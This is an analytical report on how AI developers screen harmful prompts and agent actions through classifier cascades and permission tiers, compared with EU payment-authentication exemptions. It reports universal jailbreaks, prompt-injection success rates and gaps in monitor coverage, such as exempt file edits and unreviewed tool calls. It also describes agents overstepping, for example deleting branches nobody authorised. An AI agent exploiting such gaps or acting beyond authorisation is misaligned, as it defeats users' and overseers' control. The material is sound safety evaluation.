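The probe was better on known jailbreaks and long prompts, but much worse on rewritten attacks and on conversations that gradually turned harmful. Both methods flagged many harmless security questions, which can look much like requests for help with an attack.

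Google's cascade differs from Anthropic's in having two thresholds. It accepts a prompt whose probe score is below the lower one, flags a prompt above the upper one immediately, and sends only those in between to the language model. If a is the share of harmful prompts above the upper threshold and b the share in between, the overall catch rate is

a + b·r2,

where r2 is the language model's catch rate on the prompts in between. The first stage still caps the total, at a + b. This design saves computing on obvious attacks, but a false alarm above the upper threshold never gets a second look.

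Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report beating Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. By the cost formula, that would mean sending Flash at most 2% of prompts of average length. The two figures therefore probably describe different settings, unless the prompts sent to Flash were unusually short.

Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to the language model increased the error, because its verdicts replaced probe verdicts that were more often right. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every level of spending, even though it costs more.

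These comparisons depend on the weight given to each kind of error. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary material ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a harmless security question less than half as heavily as a miss. A developer more worried about misses might choose differently. Kramár and colleagues also warn that the error bars are wide and overlap for most of the settings. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini, but they do not report refusal or escalation rates for live traffic.

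### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage cascade. First, a fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about biological and chemical risks or about cybersecurity. If it is, a second model, the safety reasoner, works out where the answer falls in a list of threats and blocks the answer if the risk is high. OpenAI kept this design for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

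Recognising a topic is easier than recognising bad intent, particularly when a user is trying to hide that intent. A topic filter should therefore have a high r1, but also a high escalation rate. A student's question about viruses might go to the safety reasoner even though nothing about it is suspicious. OpenAI raises both r1 and the escalation rate further by running several topic classifiers and escalating a conversation if any of them flags it.

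In July 2026, OpenAI added classifiers that, for some higher-risk uses, monitor the model's activations as it generates an answer. If the classifiers detect signs that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. After a false alarm, the user sees a short delay instead of a refusal.

OpenAI published catch rates for the two-stage system as a whole:

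| Subject | Overall | Prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 94.8% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 80.6% | 74.9% | 79.8% |

The overall figures are higher than those for prompts or answers alone, presumably because a conversation counts as caught if the system flags either one. If so, checking prompts as well as answers adds five percentage points in biology but less than one in cybersecurity, where the system usually misses the prompt when it misses the answer.

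Each stage must catch at least 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases that reach it, according to the catch-rate formula, but the figures don't show which stage causes most of the misses. OpenAI deliberately made the test set difficult with borderline cases from live traffic, cases from its investigators and synthetic examples, so the miss rate on typical harmful requests may be lower. OpenAI doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the same test, and a catch rate can't show how good a check is without one.

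OpenAI argues that a single miss matters less in biology, because someone trying to cause severe harm would probably need repeated, tailored help. If that person needs five harmful answers and the system has an independent 5.2% chance of missing each request, the chance that the first five all get through is about one in 2.6 million. With unlimited retries, the person would need about 96 requests on average, and the system would catch about 91 of them, which could draw attention to the account. A universal jailbreak undermines this argument, because the misses are then no longer independent.

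Topic filters also leave gaps by design, because content outside the chosen topics never reaches the safety reasoner. The filter therefore works much like an exemption for that content. Anthropic's cascade covers weapons of mass destruction, Google's covers cyberattacks, and OpenAI's covers both cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. None of them targets fraud, for instance, and their catch rates don't measure how well other safeguards handle it. The catch rates also don't cover harm that someone spreads over several separate conversations.

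### Tests by outsiders

Nearly all these figures come from the companies that built the systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds. OpenAI reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long agent tasks, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

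This is a much worse result than Anthropic's single vulnerability in 1,736 hours, but the tests were very different. Unlike ordinary attackers, the institute could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought and OpenAI's exact policy wording, and it received the classifiers' verdicts in real time. It also tested a different subject. Its results show how quickly skilled testers with inside information can defeat a deployed cascade, but not that OpenAI's system is weaker than Anthropic's.

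OpenAI's own automated search, which used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, also found a universal jailbreak. With blocking switched off, the model using this jailbreak solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI made further changes, it solved none. The drop from 83.0% to 10.0% measures how well the safeguards handled the attack before OpenAI responded to it, while the later drop to zero shows only that OpenAI fixed this particular attack.

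OpenAI reports that four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak for GPT-6 Astra that met its severity criteria. These testers received feedback on which parts of the system had blocked them. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop cyberattacks, and the company added protections against them.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, measured both correct and mistaken refusals. According to OpenAI, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. The figures include refusals by the model itself, so they don't isolate the effect of the cascade.

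OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol's stricter cybersecurity safeguards get in the way of some harmless work, so it lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. The retry option lowers B, the checking rule's term for the harm done by a wrong block, which justifies a stricter threshold. Verified security and biology researchers can also apply for access with fewer restrictions.

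## Permission tiers for agent actions

An agent's action can do damage immediately, so it has to be checked before it runs. Claude Code originally asked the user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users who tired of the prompts could turn them off entirely or use a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. But users had to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and it interfered with work that needed the network.

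In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, a classifier decides most of these approvals. Anthropic had real examples of agents overstepping while trying to help and of agents misjudging what an action would affect, so it tuned the classifier to catch both. Its blocks also apply if planted instructions have taken over the agent.

### One action through three tiers

In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository). Claude listed the branches on the shared server and ran a command that deleted those whose names matched a pattern. Under auto mode, that command would pass through three tiers.

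The first tier applies fixed rules, which are Claude Code's built-in list of tools that change nothing and any rules the user adds. A deletion command isn't on the built-in list, so it goes to the next tier unless a user's rule covers it. Reading a file changes nothing but can still expose a secret, and newer versions of Claude Code ask the user the first time Claude tries to read a file outside the project.

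The second tier exempts file edits inside the project directory. According to Anthropic's documentation, edits to certain protected files are an exception and go to the classifier even if the user has written a rule allowing them. Deleting branches on a server isn't a file edit, so the command moves on to the next tier.

The third tier is the classifier, which handles every action the first two don't. It starts with a fast filter. In the March version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the conversation and output a single token, yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the filter doesn't flag a command, the command runs.

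If the filter flags the action, the same model reviews it again, reasoning step by step before giving a verdict. The two prompts differ only in their final instruction, so the system can reuse almost all the computation from the first pass. In the branch example, the second review should confirm the block, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Claude then receives the denial, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block.

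Anthropic now runs many of these checks on its own servers. If the server returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

### What the classifier reads

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes Claude's prose because it could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for instance if Claude claimed that the user had implicitly approved the action. It also removes the results of tool calls, because a web page or file might contain planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, including Claude's prose and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

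With this design, if Claude tries to cancel a job called "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked up the name or made it up. Anthropic has since restored some of the missing context. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether the destination of a code upload is public or private, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

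The March version had more than twenty rules for blocking actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, use untrusted code or services, or bypass other people's review. Newer versions divide such rules into hard and soft denials. The user's approval can lift a soft denial but not a hard one, such as the denial for sending private data outside the organisation. To lift a soft denial, the user has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" doesn't authorise Claude to overwrite a branch's history, because the user hasn't named the branch. By default, each approval covers one action.

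A separate probe scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning before Claude reads the results. A successful attack therefore has to get past the probe, redirect the agent, and lead to an action that the classifier accepts.

### Chained commands and sub-agents

When Claude joins several commands into one line, the classifier treats them as a single action. Downloading a file and running a program are each ordinary, but a line that downloads a program and immediately runs it could give a stranger control of the computer. If Claude writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates what the script does. This works like a short-range aggregation rule, which treats linked items as one when applying a threshold.

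Reviewing a whole program at once can also leave gaps. In a feature called Code Mode, Claude writes code that calls several tools. The classifier reviews the code before it runs but doesn't review the individual calls inside it, so the check depends on how much the code reveals about what those calls will do.

Claude can also delegate part of a task to a sub-agent, a second agent with its own conversation. In that conversation, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything the main agent requests looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the sub-agent starts, while it can still see whether the user asked for it. Each of the sub-agent's actions then goes through the same three tiers. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews its work in case it followed planted instructions. If the review finds a problem, the main agent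 still receives the sub-agent's report, with a warning added, but any damage has already happened.

### What the second look gains and loses

Anthropic published these error rates for the March 2026 version:

| Test material | Error measured | Fast filter alone | With the second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
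| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but it also lets through about one in nine of the overeager actions that the filter correctly flagged.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much damage a dangerous action does. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous and each wrong block costs $1 in delay. Ignoring computing costs, the second look saves money if the average dangerous action does less than about $7,800 of damage. Above that, the stricter filter alone would be better. Anthropic says that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

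The 17% figure rests on only 52 examples, nine of which were missed, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% figure doesn't correspond to a whole number of examples, so it is presumably an average over repeated runs. Its interval would be about 2% to 17%. Although the intervals overlap, the second look can only raise the miss rate, because it can only clear actions that the filter flagged. The size of the increase, however, depends on five or six examples. The 0.4% false-alarm rate is much more precise, with an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%.

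In each of the 52 examples Anthropic found, either an employee denied the action at the time or someone flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which might be harder for the classifier to detect.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

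### Repeated denials

After three denials in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This is meant to stop an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want.

The limit reduces the number of attempts, but some can still succeed. If the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each dangerous action, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time. Attempts at the same goal tend to resemble each other, so the true figure is probably between 17% and 43%.

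In March, Claude Code ended runs after too many denials if no user was available to ask. According to the current documentation, it now only withholds the blocked action and lets these unattended runs continue.

Harmless work should rarely reach the limits. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session would need about 5,000 checked actions on average to reach 20 wrong denials. With the fast filter alone, it would need about 235. But in practice, wrong denials come in clusters, and Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

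### An independent test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks in April 2026. The tasks asked Claude to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart failing services or delete stored files. Some requests named an exact target, while others only hinted at one, as in "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". The requests also varied in how many targets they might cover and whether those targets belonged to a live system.

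Fixed rules determined which targets the user had authorised for each task, based on details such as the ticket number and the owner. An action counted as unsafe if it affected anything else. A Claude model labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 44 of the labels. Reversing the six disputed labels would change the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

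Claude attempted 253 actions that changed something:

| Actions | Total | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| Reviewed by the classifier | 160 | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| Exempt file edits | 93 | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall miss rate is 73.8% to 87.4%. Exempt file edits made up 36.8% of the actions. Many of them happened because Claude couldn't find the command it expected, so it edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects instead. It used another available tool that happened to be exempt and wasn't trying to evade the classifier.

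The exemption accounts for fewer than half of the misses. If the classifier had reviewed the exempt edits and caught the same share of unsafe ones as it did elsewhere, the overall miss rate would still have been about 70%.

The test may exaggerate the danger of exempt edits in ordinary projects, where changing a local list of jobs wouldn't normally cancel the jobs themselves. But some organisations use software that reads configuration files and changes a live system to match. There, an edit could do damage before anyone inspects it. Anthropic's argument that users can review edits through version control holds only if someone does so before the edit takes effect.

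Anthropic has since closed part of this gap. When Claude commits a change (records it in the repository's history) or uploads it, the classifier now checks whether running it would send secrets elsewhere or publish more than before. The edits themselves are still exempt. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a comparison of approval systems for coding agents, used a later version of auto mode in which file operations inside the working directory still skipped the classifier.

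The miss rate was 94.4% when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered the widest range of targets. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier treats bulk operations as suspicious instead of checking whether the user authorised each target. The evidence for this is weak. The published confidence intervals, 83.3% to 100% and 65.6% to 88.9%, overlap, although the paper says they don't. The mix of tasks also differed between the two groups.

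The classifier missed fewer unsafe actions on live systems than on low-impact ones (74.7% compared with 88.1%), but it blocked far more safe actions there (34.8% compared with 9.2%).

Ji and colleagues also ran the same tasks with permission checks switched off. Claude completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely without auto mode and 42 with it. With only one run per task, a difference of four is too small to show a benefit.

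### Why 17% and 81% measure different things

Anthropic's 17% is the classifier's miss rate on overeager actions that people had noticed in real work. The 81% from Ji and colleagues also includes actions that never reached the classifier, so 70.3% is the closer comparison, but it and the 17% come from very different cases.

Ji and colleagues designed their tasks so that authorised and unauthorised targets looked alike. To tell them apart, the classifier often needed to know who owned a job or which environment it belonged to. That information may appear only in tool results, which Anthropic removes from the classifier's input. A harmful command in Anthropic's sample might be recognisable from the command itself, for example because it overwrites a branch's history, but a command that cancels a colleague's job can look exactly like one that cancels your own.

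The miss rate in everyday use depends on what share of dangerous actions are ambiguous in this way, which is unknown. With miss rates of 81% for ambiguous actions and 17% for the rest, the overall rate would be about 23% if a tenth of dangerous actions were ambiguous and 49% if half were.

Both tests also predate improvements to the classifier. Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. These attacks were deliberate, so the improvement may not carry over to an agent that misunderstands an ambiguous request.

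### How much human approval catches

Even a 17% miss rate might be an improvement if people miss more. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. That alone doesn't show that people have stopped paying attention, because if only one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. A better sign is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, so they are willing to object when they have something substantial to read.

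Anthropic also commissioned an experiment to measure how many dangerous commands people catch. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did no damage.

The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

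Adding these reviewers behind auto mode would hardly have helped in this experiment. They caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% instead of 89.0%. Having people approve everything the classifier passed would also have taken a great deal of time.

However, the testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. An engineer looking after a company's live database might read prompts more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier to classify than Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests. The experiment supports auto mode as a replacement for routine clicking, but it doesn't show that auto mode is better than an attentive expert.

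Anthropic also had a model review real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, rating the harm in each and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The sample also doesn't measure how often harm occurred in unflagged sessions.

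Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these comparisons, and it had a commercial interest in the result. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation that it resists planted instructions.

### Exemptions that users write for themselves

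Users also avoid prompts by writing rules that approve certain commands automatically. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands. It says 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so a rule allowing every Python command permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

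These exemptions weaken manual approval before fatigue begins, because the riskiest commands may never produce a prompt. While active, auto mode suspends the broad rules, so the commands they covered go to the classifier. Auto mode keeps narrow rules, such as one that allows the command for running a project's tests.

Even a narrow rule can approve an option or file name that its author never considered, because it usually matches only the beginning of a command. Anthropic's documentation describes a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier regardless of such rules. The setting is off by default because each check adds a delay.

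### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a sandbox as its first tier. In its usual configuration, the agent can read files, edit them within a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. It needs approval to do anything beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a system that sends approval requests to a second agent instead of the user.

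Both products exempt edits inside the project, but they treat shell commands differently. In auto mode, a shell command normally goes to the classifier unless it is read-only or a user's rule allows it. In Codex, a command that stays inside the sandbox needs no review, because the sandbox limits damage elsewhere, but files inside the sandbox are still at risk.

In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times.

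The reviewing agent has access to more information than Anthropic's classifier does. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, it can read relevant tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, which could help it find out who owns a job before approving the job's cancellation. But this access also exposes the reviewer to text that an attacker may have written, and OpenAI's red-teamers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

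Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. This 9.7% miss rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which comes from real cases. Synthetic cases may be easier, since Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of synthetic examples of data leaks. OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. Since users often approve requests without reading them, some of its denials may have been correct.

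Codex stops the current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Unlike auto mode's limit of 20 denials per session, this rule won't interrupt a long task because of occasional false alarms, but it doesn't count denials from more than 50 reviews ago.

OpenAI has also found broad allow-rules among its own staff. A sizable minority had allowed every command beginning with "python", and one person had a rule always allowing Codex to launch another copy of itself with the safeguards off. OpenAI's documentation warns that such rules can remove the boundary that Auto-review is supposed to guard.

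Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to run the only direct comparison of the two products here. The comparison tested prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

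The result reflects the models more than the permission systems. With permission checks switched off, attacks on the Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, which is clearer evidence that a permission check can help. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

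None of the attacks in the test succeeded, but the true success rate for similar attacks could still be as high as about 4% if all ten runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, because the test then amounts to 72 independent trials. Willison doubted that any version of auto mode could catch a malicious software package whose installation looks like a routine step. People have since reported successful prompt injection against coding agents.

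Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. From version 2.1.283, it is the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, although organisations can turn it off. Codex instead sends approval requests to the user by default, according to *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026), so users have to turn Auto-review on. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) reports that OpenAI added a command-line option for this in August.

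## Low-value and low-risk exemptions in payment law

Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves which agent actions skip review, but the law sets the exemptions for European payment firms. These firms must apply strong customer authentication, with two factors such as a password and a phone, to most electronic payments. The European Commission's 2018 regulation, which has applied since September 2019, lists the exemptions and their conditions. Some conditions limit how much money can move before the next authentication. Others withdraw an exemption when a firm's fraud rate gets too high, or restrict who can receive the money.

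### A cap with a counter

Article 16 of the regulation covers remote payments, such as online purchases. A payment service provider (a bank or other firm that handles payments) can skip authentication if the payment is no more than €30 and the payer hasn't used up an allowance since they last authenticated. The allowance is either €100 in total or five payments. Article 11 sets similar rules for contactless payments in shops, with a cap of €50 per payment and an allowance of €150 or five payments.

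Without the allowance, someone with stolen card details could empty an account €30 at a time. The counter is a simple aggregation rule because the treatment of each payment depends on the ones before it.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts these standards, answers questions about how to apply them. According to its answer *Contactless payments at point of sale*, a provider can use either counter and doesn't need both. According to *Application of limits for Strong customer authentication (SCA) exemption*, a provider can also decide payment by payment, but then it has to check both counters and authenticate as soon as either limit is reached.

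### The most a thief could spend

Article 16 counts only "previous" payments, not the one in progress. Under the €100 counter, a thief could make three payments of €30 and one of €10, which add up to exactly €100, and then one more of €30, for a total of €130. Under the five-payment counter, the thief could make six payments of €30, or €180 in total, because the sixth has only five before it.

The EBA's wording implies lower limits. It allows more than five payments if they total less than €100, and more than €100 if the payer has made fewer than five payments since the last authentication. On that reading, the fifth payment is the last exempt one.

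| Exemption | Counter | Maximum on the regulation's wording | Maximum on the EBA's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote, up to €30 each | Total amount | €130 | Just under €100 |
| Remote, up to €30 each | Number of payments | €180 | €150 |
| Contactless, up to €50 each | Total amount | €200 | Just under €150 |
| Contactless, up to €50 each | Number of payments | €250 | €250 |

The last row is the same on both readings because Article 11 leaves out the word "previous" when it counts payments.

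The choice of counter also affects honest customers. Under the EBA's wording, someone buying €3 items online could make 33 purchases before authenticating under the €100 counter, but only five under the five-payment counter. For €30 items, the limits are three purchases under the €100 counter and five under the payment counter. The payment counter therefore interrupts customers sooner for small purchases, and later for larger ones, than the €100 counter does, which is the reverse of what a check based on expected harm would do.

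The figures in the table apply to one card with an unused allowance. A thief may get less, because the owner's exempt purchases use up part of the allowance. But a thief with two of the owner's cards could get twice as much, since each payment instrument has its own counter, according to the EBA's *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits*. Giving a relative permission to use the account doesn't create another allowance.

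The EBA's *Unsuccessful authentications and declined transactions effect on the counters of cumulative amount* says that only successful payments need to count towards the limit, although a provider can choose a stricter method. This answered a concern that a fraudster's declined payments would use up the real customer's allowance. Counting only successful payments spares the customer some trouble, but it also means that a thief's failed attempts need not trigger authentication any sooner.

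The allowance resets whenever the payer authenticates. If the owner of a stolen card number makes an authenticated online purchase every week and doesn't notice the theft, the thief could in principle spend another €180 each week, or €720 over four weeks. The counter limits losses between authentications, and the total loss depends on how soon somebody notices the theft. The provider can ask for authentication before the allowance runs out if its fraud monitoring finds something suspicious.

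Separate counters reduce this problem for contactless payments. A plastic card and the version of it stored on a phone count separately even if both draw on the same account, according to the EBA's *Application of the low-value contactless exemption*. The EBA was answering a question whose submitter pointed out that, with a shared counter, an owner who authenticated on their phone would unknowingly renew the allowance on a stolen card. The contactless counter resets only after an authenticated in-person payment or a cash machine transaction, not after an authenticated online purchase, according to the EBA's *Contactless payments at point of sale*.

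None of these rules limits what one thief can take from many cards. Someone with 10,000 stolen card numbers could spend up to about €1 million at €100 each, and no single card's counter would show anything unusual. A provider or card network has to compare payments across accounts to notice the pattern.

### A score tied to measured fraud

Article 18 exempts remote payments that the provider's own analysis rates as low-risk. The provider must score each payment's risk in real time, based on factors such as the payer's past spending and the locations of the payer and payee. It can't use the exemption if it finds abnormal behaviour, unusual information about the payer's device, malicious software, a known fraud pattern or a suspicious location.

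The size of payment that a provider can exempt also depends on its fraud rate:

| Largest exempt payment | Highest fraud rate allowed for cards | Highest fraud rate allowed for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |

A provider with a card fraud rate of 0.05%, for example, can exempt card payments of up to €250 but must authenticate larger ones unless another exemption applies. At the highest card fraud rate allowed for each limit, the expected loss would be 5 cents on a €500 payment, 15 cents on €250 and 13 cents on €100. The rule is therefore strictest for the largest payments, where a wrong score costs the most.

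The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of that type over 90 days. It includes both authenticated and exempt payments, and fraud counts even if the provider recovers the money. If q is the exempt share by value, a the fraud rate on authenticated payments and e the rate on exempt ones, then the overall rate is

F = (1 − q)·a + q·e.

To keep F at or below a limit L, the provider needs

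e ≤ a + (L − a)/q.

Suppose authenticated payments have a fraud rate of 0.04% and the provider wants to exempt payments of up to €250, so L is 0.06%. The fraud rate on exempt payments can be as high as 0.14% if they make up a fifth of the provider's payments by value, but only 0.09% if they make up two fifths. A provider can therefore exempt payments with a fairly high fraud rate as long as they make up a small share of the total value.

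A provider that exceeds its limit has to tell the regulator immediately and explain how it will bring the rate down. After two consecutive quarters above the limit, it must stop using the exemption for that type and size of payment. It can resume after one quarter back within the limit, once it has given the regulator evidence. An auditor also has to check the scoring model and the reported fraud rates at least once a year. In the first year, and at least every three years after that, the auditor must come from outside the firm.

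Two quarters is a long time for an attack to continue. If a provider handles €100 million of remote card payments a quarter and its fraud rate doubles from 0.06% to 0.12%, customers or payment firms lose an extra €120,000 over those two quarters before the law requires the provider to stop using the exemption, though it can stop sooner.

This design prevents an optimistic forecast from keeping an exemption in place indefinitely. As in the earlier example of the shop that stopped reviewing small refunds, an exemption can attract new fraud. Under Article 18, that extra fraud would raise F and eventually end the exemption.

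However, the design needs a reliable count of fraud. Account holders have a strong reason to report missing money, so banks eventually learn about much of the fraud they missed. But if a chatbot helps someone write a scam letter, the victim may never know that a model was involved. An AI developer copying Article 18 would need some other way to measure the harm its exemptions let through.

### A list of trusted payees

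Article 13 lets a payer keep a list of trusted payees with their bank. Adding or changing a payee requires authentication, but payments to someone already on the list don't. The article sets no limit on the size or number of these payments.

Nearly all the protection under this exemption depends on the decision to add a payee. A thief with only stolen login details can't authenticate, so they can't add their own account and use the exemption to send money to themselves. But a fraudster who persuades the account holder to add them faces no further mandatory authentication. A thief could also misuse a genuine payee, for example by ordering goods from a shop the account holder had listed. Claude Code users who write broad allow-rules take a similar risk.

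Recurring payments have a tighter version of this exemption. Under Article 14, the payer authenticates when setting up the series, and later payments are exempt only if they go to the same payee for the same amount. A gym that charges €40 a month can't use the exemption to take €400. The drawback is that bills with varying amounts don't qualify.

Other exemptions depend on where the money goes or how the payment works. A customer can move money between their own accounts at the same bank without authenticating, since a thief who did this would still have to get the money out. Payments at ticket machines and parking meters are exempt because authentication there could cause queues. Dedicated corporate payment systems are exempt if regulators accept that they are at least as secure as the ordinary rules require.

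### Who pays when an exempt payment is fraudulent

Under EU payment law, a payer bears no loss from an unauthorised payment if their provider didn't require strong authentication, unless the payer acted fraudulently. The EBA's *Liability for fraud when SCA exemption used* gives a Commission department's unofficial opinion on how this rule applies to exemptions. The payer's provider refunds the payer. If the payee's provider triggered the exemption, it must then compensate the payer's provider. Contracts with business customers can set different terms.

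Both the payer's and the payee's payment providers can apply the low-value exemption to card payments, but the payer's provider makes the final decision, according to the EBA's *Applicability of exemption under RTS Article 16 for payee's PSPs (acquirers)*. If it rejects the exemption, it can ask for authentication or decline the payment.

The firm that chooses the exemption pays for the fraud, so it has a reason to choose carefully, but it may still skip the check. On a €30 purchase with a fraud rate of 0.11%, the expected loss is about 3.3 cents, and authentication that halved it would save about 1.7 cents. If one customer in a hundred gives up when asked to authenticate, a shop that makes €3 on the sale loses 3 cents on average, so the shop and its provider are jointly better off using the exemption. This calculation leaves out the time a victim spends noticing the fraud and claiming the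 money back.

Customers nevertheless bear a large part of fraud losses overall. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the EBA and the European Central Bank (ECB), found that customers bore 38% of card fraud losses and about 85% of credit transfer fraud losses in 2024. These figures include authenticated payments, so they don't show that providers are failing to refund exempt ones. For transfers, the report suggests that some providers may treat every authenticated payment as authorised by the customer, which would leave the customer with the loss.

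### Fraud with and without authentication

The regulation requires providers to record fraud separately for each exemption, so the exemptions can be compared. Within the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of authenticated ones in 2024, by both value and number. When the other provider was outside the area, the rate without authentication was three times as high by value and four times as high by number.

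Fraud rates for remote card payments made without authentication ranged from 0.01% to 0.17% of the money spent, depending on why authentication was skipped, compared with 0.033% for all card payments. The EBA and ECB say this could mean that fraudsters target payments likely to fall under commonly used exemptions.

The 0.033% figure makes exemptions look worse than they are, because it includes payments in shops, where fraud is much rarer. The rate was 0.007% for payments in person and 0.091% for remote ones. The second figure is the fairer comparison:

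| Reason for no authentication on remote card payments | Fraud rate by value, second half of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Low value | 0.11% |
| Trusted payee | 0.02% |
| Recurring payment | 0.13% |
| Secure corporate system | 0.02% |
| Low risk score | 0.08% |
| Payment started by the merchant | 0.12% |
| Other | 0.16% |

The fraud rate for low-value payments is more than three times the rate for all card payments but only about a fifth higher than the rate for remote payments. Payments exempt because of a low risk score had a slightly lower fraud rate than remote payments overall. The highest rate is in the "other" category, which contains payments that providers reported as outside the authentication rules, such as those involving a firm outside the area.

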